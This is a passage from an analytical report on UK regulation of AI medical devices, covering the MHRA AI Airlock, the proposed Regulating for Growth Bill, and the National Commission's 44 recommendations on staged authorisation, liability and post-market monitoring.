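None of these schemes can change the law. The government's proposed Regulating for Growth Bill would create powers to change rules temporarily while firms test products in real markets. It would also provide clearer routes from successful trials to permanent rule changes, and quicker recognition of approvals from trusted foreign regulators, which the Regulatory Horizons Council recommended for AI devices in 2022. The government gives medicines and medical devices as one example of where ministers could use the Bill, and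 suggests that new statutory sandboxes at the MHRA could build on the Airlock.

The difference would matter to the maker of the chest-scan software, which has retrained its product to find more small tumours. In the Airlock, the maker can discuss with the MHRA whether the new version needs a fresh assessment. If the law requires one, the maker must still get it before hospitals can use the new version.

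Under the Bill, the MHRA might be able to lift that requirement in five hospitals for a year, provided radiologists read every scan themselves and the maker reports every missed tumour. An Approved Body could assess the new version in the meantime. If the body found nothing that the hospitals had missed, the MHRA would have some evidence that the fresh assessment was unnecessary.

But patients in those five hospitals would face a risk that the existing rule is supposed to prevent, the concern Baroness Hayter had raised with Willetts. They might not know that their hospital was taking part, and somebody would have to compensate a patient whose tumour the new version missed. The government promised "robust oversight" of MHRA sandboxes, but its July outline did not explain how they would handle consent or liability, or when a trial would have to stop.

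Ministers can already change device law for the whole country, with Parliament's agreement, after no more than a consultation, so trying a change on a few closely monitored patients first may be safer. This works only if the regulator is willing to end a trial that goes badly. Another part of the Bill could make that harder by strengthening regulators' duty to support economic growth, with formal steers from ministers and new reporting requirements. A regulator might then have to explain to ministers why it had stopped a promising product.

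Business Quarter still described the Bill as "proposed" on 25 November 2026, so the MHRA cannot use these powers yet. The government names the office as a partner in the Bill's plans for pavement robots, but not in those for medicine. In July, the government merged the office's department with the Department for Business and Trade, which published the July outline, so the office may now have more influence over the Bill (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026).

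### How the office measures itself

In its first annual report, in October 2025, the Regulatory Innovation Office said it had engaged with more than 150 businesses and worked with over 40 regulators, which are measures of activity rather than results. It also cited over £100 billion of economic output in its four priority sectors, but this figure measures the size of the sectors, not the office's contribution to them. Its main achievement in health was the MHRA's AI tools for staff, which had only just received their grant.

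The office had more results to report in other fields. It said a new risk assessment process at the Civil Aviation Authority had cut approval times for complex drone flights by more than 60%. It expected its projects to halve approval times for foods such as meat grown from cells, and it agreed with the Food Standards Agency to track how long companies spend at each stage. In July 2026 the government said a public dashboard would track the results on novel foods. It announced no similar measure for AI in healthcare, where the office could at least track how long makers wait for an Approved Body and how many safety incidents follow.

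Some of the credit given to the office is also doubtful. The government said in July 2026 that the AI Airlock was "set up with support from" the office, but the Airlock predates the office.

The best independent evidence concerns the Pioneer Fund. The National Centre for Social Research evaluated an earlier round and, according to the UK government, found that the money had helped regulators try approaches they would not otherwise have tried. This does not establish whether any patient received better or earlier treatment.

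The office does not appear to have published a second annual report as of early December 2026. It promised to keep monitoring the Pioneer Fund's projects after their funding ended in September, so it should now be able to say whether ARISE made the MHRA's assessors faster and whether they missed more.

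## The National Commission and the dispute over speed and safety, September 2025 to December 2026

On 26 September 2025, the MHRA announced the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which would advise it on new rules for medical AI. The Commission had no legal powers and its members were unpaid. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, had led the Regulatory Horizons Council's 2022 study of the same subject. His deputy, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner.

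Ministers presented the Commission mainly as a way to speed up AI adoption. In the UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, they promised quicker access to the latest tools and a new rulebook in 2026. They also said the Commission would bring in experts from companies like Google and Microsoft. None of the twelve core members they listed worked at either company, and suppliers contributed mainly through a technology working group.

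The Regulatory Innovation Office has very little documented involvement in the Commission's work. Neither the launch announcement nor the MHRA's page, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, mentions it. The links are Denniston's earlier study for the Council, a body the office now sponsors, and Lord Willetts's name on the press release for the government's reply in October 2026.

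### Whose commission?

The MHRA set up the Commission, provided its secretariat and oversaw its research, although the government calls the Commission independent. The agency's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, chaired one of the four working groups. A commission with these ties might hesitate to criticise the MHRA, and one of the Commission's main proposals was to give the MHRA stronger powers.

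Some members also had ties to the industry. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the technology group, holds a Cambridge professorship named after Google's AI company DeepMind and is chief scientist at Trent AI. Brian Anderson, who runs the American Coalition for Health AI, said he would bring "the voice of the private sector". Hughes was the only core member whose post exists specifically to protect patients. The industry ties don't show that anyone distorted a recommendation, and medical AI experts without such ties would be hard to find. The Commission published its members' declarations of interest with its report.

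### What 761 responses can show

The Commission's call for evidence was open to anyone and ran from December 2025 to 2 February 2026. It received 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026). Most of these individuals were patients, members of the public or health professionals.

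At least 58% of each group of respondents thought the existing rules on safety and performance were insufficient, and at least 61% said the same about post-market surveillance. The groups disagreed about whether the rules were too loose or too restrictive. Among patients and the public, 77% thought them too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought them restrictive. Health professionals were more likely to consider them loose than restrictive (52% to 37%), but the organisations that provide care were more likely to consider them restrictive (48% to 38%). One possible reason is that hospitals have to wait for products, while clinicians are held responsible for the errors those products make.

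These percentages describe the people who replied and may not represent everyone else. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 worry about medical AI and 800 do not. If one in ten of the worried people answers a consultation, but only one in 100 of the others, then 20 worried people and eight others will reply. Worried people would make up 71% of the replies but only 20% of the town. Firms also select themselves, since a company delayed by the rules has more reason to reply.

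The Commission says that more than 12,000 people contributed in all, most of them presumably through surveys and polls, including a nationally representative Ipsos poll. The Health Foundation, a charity and the Commission's research partner, also held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. A group of 78 is too small for useful percentages, but its members had time to discuss the trade-offs. The call for evidence also found strong support for human oversight, so that finding is fairly reliable. The 77% who thought the rules too loose is not a reliable estimate of British opinion.

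### The 44 recommendations

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its 44 recommendations on 10 September, under three themes. "Proportionate lifecycle regulation" covers how a device reaches the market and what happens to it afterwards. "System-wide responsibility and safe management" covers the duties of hospitals and clinicians as well as makers. "Trust, transparency and predictability" includes telling patients when AI is involved in their care and letting the public look up safety information, including incidents, about a particular device.

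HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission found makers certify many AI products themselves as Class I, the lowest risk class, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the risks. The Airlock's experts had made a similar criticism. The Commission wants a new classification system and a clearer definition of a medical device. Both changes could affect ambient scribes, the simplest of which the MHRA had just placed outside the device rules.

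Stricter classification would also lengthen the queue for the Approved Bodies. The trade body techUK had asked for regulation based on risk and use, with a fast track for low-risk products. The Commission also wants a proportionate approach to low-risk devices, so their positions may be similar, but it is difficult to decide which products are low-risk without examining them.

The Commission wants the MHRA to let makers plan updates and get them authorised in advance. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that any new rules for AI will have to fit the draft device regulations, which already cover change control plans.

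The most novel proposal is staged authorisation, in which a new model would go into use early under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation if it performed well. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. The Council had suggested something similar, called provisional registration, in 2022.

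Monitoring would then continue for as long as the device is in use. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and have a set way to report that a product is getting worse. The Commission also wants a better Yellow Card scheme. Some health professionals who answered the call for evidence did not know that the scheme already covers medical devices.

Makers that break the rules could face fines. Industry had also complained about enforcement, but for different reasons. ABHI (2026), which represents health technology companies, said in its evidence that enforcement was not very visible in the areas where clarity mattered most.

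### The chest-scan software on the proposed route

Suppose the maker of the chest-scan software builds a new model that finds smaller tumours. Here is how its path might change.

| Step | Existing route | Proposed route |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into use | An Approved Body assesses the product before any sale | The product can start with a limited authorisation while evidence builds up |
| First hospitals | Any hospital that decides to buy it | Hospitals that can show they are ready to supervise it |
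| Division of duties | Varies with each purchase | A contract states which risks the maker controls and which the hospital controls |
| Retraining the model | May need a fresh assessment | Can go ahead within limits agreed in advance |
| Use over the years | The maker monitors it and reports incidents | The maker also reports regularly on performance |
| Information for patients | A database gives the risk class and manufacturer | Patients can search for safety information and incidents |

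The maker would reach its first patients sooner but remain under scrutiny for longer. How much sooner depends on details the government has not yet decided, such as how much evidence a product needs before the first stage.

A small first stage limits the number of patients at risk, but with so few patients it provides little evidence about uncommon errors. Suppose five hospitals run the new software on 6,000 scans, 60 of which show a tumour, and it finds 54 of them. That is 90%, but with so few tumours the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%. Narrowing the range to about three points either way would take nearly 400 tumours, or some 40,000 scans. The software would therefore still need monitoring after full authorisation.

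Patients' consent is another problem. In *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the Health Research Authority asked for greater clarity about when work with AI counts as research. The first stage looks much like research because it is designed to gather evidence on an unproven product. If it is research, it will normally need ethical review and patients may have to agree to take part, whereas if it is ordinary care, they might only learn that the hospital uses AI.

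### The government accepts everything

The government answered the Commission in 26 days, compared with 28 months for the Council's 2022 study. On 6 October 2026 it accepted all 44 recommendations. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) sets out ten priority areas and first steps for each recommendation.

The MHRA's press release *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists Willetts as one of its issuers, with the health innovation minister James Frith and Kanishka Narayan MP. It assigns the work itself to the MHRA and its partners in the health system. The release therefore shows that the office publicly backed the reforms, but not that it shaped them.

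In March 2025 the government was less receptive to several of the same ideas, including contracts on monitoring and provisional registration. It has clearly changed its position, but accepting a recommendation does not always commit it to implementing that recommendation in full. For example, the Commission recommended that the MHRA introduce staged authorisation, and the government has committed to "exploring" it.

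The MHRA promised draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026, and that deadline had not passed at the start of the month. It will consult on classification in 2027. The government is due to publish a roadmap by spring 2027, with dates and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations.

The MHRA has kept to some of its timetable. The Commission was due to report in summer 2026 and did so in September, and the third phase of the AI Airlock opened for applications on the day of the government's reply. But ministers had originally promised a new rulebook in 2026, and so far there are only recommendations and a commitment to plan how to carry them out. Consultation on the first recommendation has not yet begun.

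Airlock Phase 3 will test how to monitor AI devices and manage changes to them after hospitals start using them. This fills a gap, since few of the earlier products were used on current patients. The MHRA planned to choose the first firms in November 2026, too late for their tests to inform the draft guidance due in December. The draft will have to rely on the earlier phases, but the Phase 3 results could still improve the final version.

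### Does waiting do more harm?

Few of the people who commented on the report opposed it, which is not surprising because the MHRA gathered many of the comments for its own press release, under the heading of supportive quotes. The groups disagree more about what should come first.

Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said that gaps in the rules had kept AI from fulfilling its potential, and he urged the government to act without delay. If software finds tumours that doctors miss, delaying its use means some patients are diagnosed later. At the launch, ministers had argued for speed by citing a 42% fall in diagnostic errors at hospitals using AI-supported diagnosis. They did not name the research, so it is hard to know which errors fell or whether those hospitals were also better in other ways.

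Patient safety bodies worry more about products arriving before anybody understands their risks. Rosie Benneyworth is interim chief executive of HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), she welcomed the Commission's report but cited ambient scribes as a technology that is spreading while its safety implications are "not fully understood". HSSIB has begun investigating their use in hospitals. A medical royal college told the Commission that speed could not take priority over safety.

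Both arguments can be right, and the case for staged authorisation depends on how fast hospitals can detect a bad product and stop using it. In a hypothetical example, hospitals adopt ten products before the evidence is complete. Nine of them work, and each finds 100 tumours a year that doctors would have missed, for a total of 900. The tenth is faulty and causes doctors to miss 1,500 a year that they would otherwise have found. If nobody notices for a year, early adoption has done more harm than good. If monitoring catches the fault after two months, the loss is 250 tumours, and early adoption is well worth it.

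Speed and safety do not always conflict. ABHI blamed delays partly on ambiguity about which products count as devices and what evidence they need. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, ai@cam, argues that much innovation cannot happen without institutions people trust. This is a good argument for clear rules, but the process can still be slow when the rules are clear. A manufacturer that knows its product is in Class IIa still has to wait for an Approved Body to assess it.

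### Who is liable?

The call for evidence covered cases where a doctor overrules software that is right and cases where a doctor follows software that is wrong. Doctors might take the blame in either case, so they have good reason to want the law settled.

Respondents disagreed about who should be liable. Some said the clinician, who makes the final decision, while others said the hospital that chose to use the product or the manufacturer that built and maintains it. Three-quarters of patients and members of the public thought existing law was unfit for AI. Among industry respondents, 62% thought the law works in most cases but leaves some cases uncertain.

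Industry's view is plausible when there is one obvious fault. It is less so when an update makes the chest-scan software worse, the hospital overlooks a warning about it, and a tired radiologist accepts the result. The software's maker, the hospital and the radiologist could each blame the other two, and the patient would have to work out whom to sue.

The Commission wants contracts to divide responsibilities between makers and hospitals, so that frontline staff do not carry them all. This should help, but such contracts mostly settle which organisation pays the other, not what an injured patient can claim. A small hospital trust may also have to accept whatever terms a large supplier offers. The Commission separately asked the health ministry, DHSC, to bring the relevant organisations together so that patients can get redress, and the government has agreed to work on this.

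A taskforce chaired by the Master of the Rolls, one of England's most senior judges, was also preparing a legal statement on harm caused by AI, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*. The taskforce had already confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so liability has to fall on a person or an organisation.

### Who pays for monitoring?

Nearly everybody supports continuous monitoring. Haris Shuaib, chief executive of Newton's Tree, called the Commission's emphasis on it "exactly right". His company sells such monitoring to hospitals and would profit from it, but he may well be correct that performance changes once a product is in routine use.

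Jennifer Dixon, the chief executive of the Health Foundation and a member of the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. Health professionals had told the Commission that heavy workloads already lead staff to underreport safety incidents.

As a rough estimate, a radiologist who rechecks 200 of the software's scans each month, at five minutes a scan, would spend about 17 hours a month on the task. Across 100 hospitals, this would occupy around ten full-time radiologists for a single product.

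Makers could pay instead, since they earn money from the product and already have a duty to monitor it. But they would pass some of the cost on to the NHS, and small firms would find the rest hardest to bear. Makers that count their own errors also have an interest in finding few. It might be sensible for the maker to pay and somebody else to check a sample of the results. The roadmap should at least name who is responsible for the monitoring, even if the decision on who pays comes later.

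### Is a human check enough?

Public support for medical AI depends on clinicians staying in charge, and companies point to clinicians' oversight to reassure people. One supplier quoted in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* said clinicians still review and sign off every note before it reaches the record.

The Cambridge researchers argue that having a "human in the loop" can become superficial, with a person formally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made. They expect this to get worse as AI agents take actions themselves and remove the points at which someone would have stopped to think. The MHRA had the same worry about the Airlock products but never measured the effect.

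Human checks are still useful, because a radiologist who catches half of the software's errors prevents a lot of harm. But it would be a mistake to let a product into use on the assumption that clinicians will catch nearly all of its errors. The Commission recommends that the MHRA give manufacturers guidance on human factors, meaning how people actually behave when they use a device, and HSSIB strongly supports this.

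Hospitals could also test the safeguard directly by mixing old scans, with the software's wrong answers attached, into a radiologist's training sessions and counting how many of those answers the radiologist corrects. If the number fell over a year, the hospital would have to change how people use the software.
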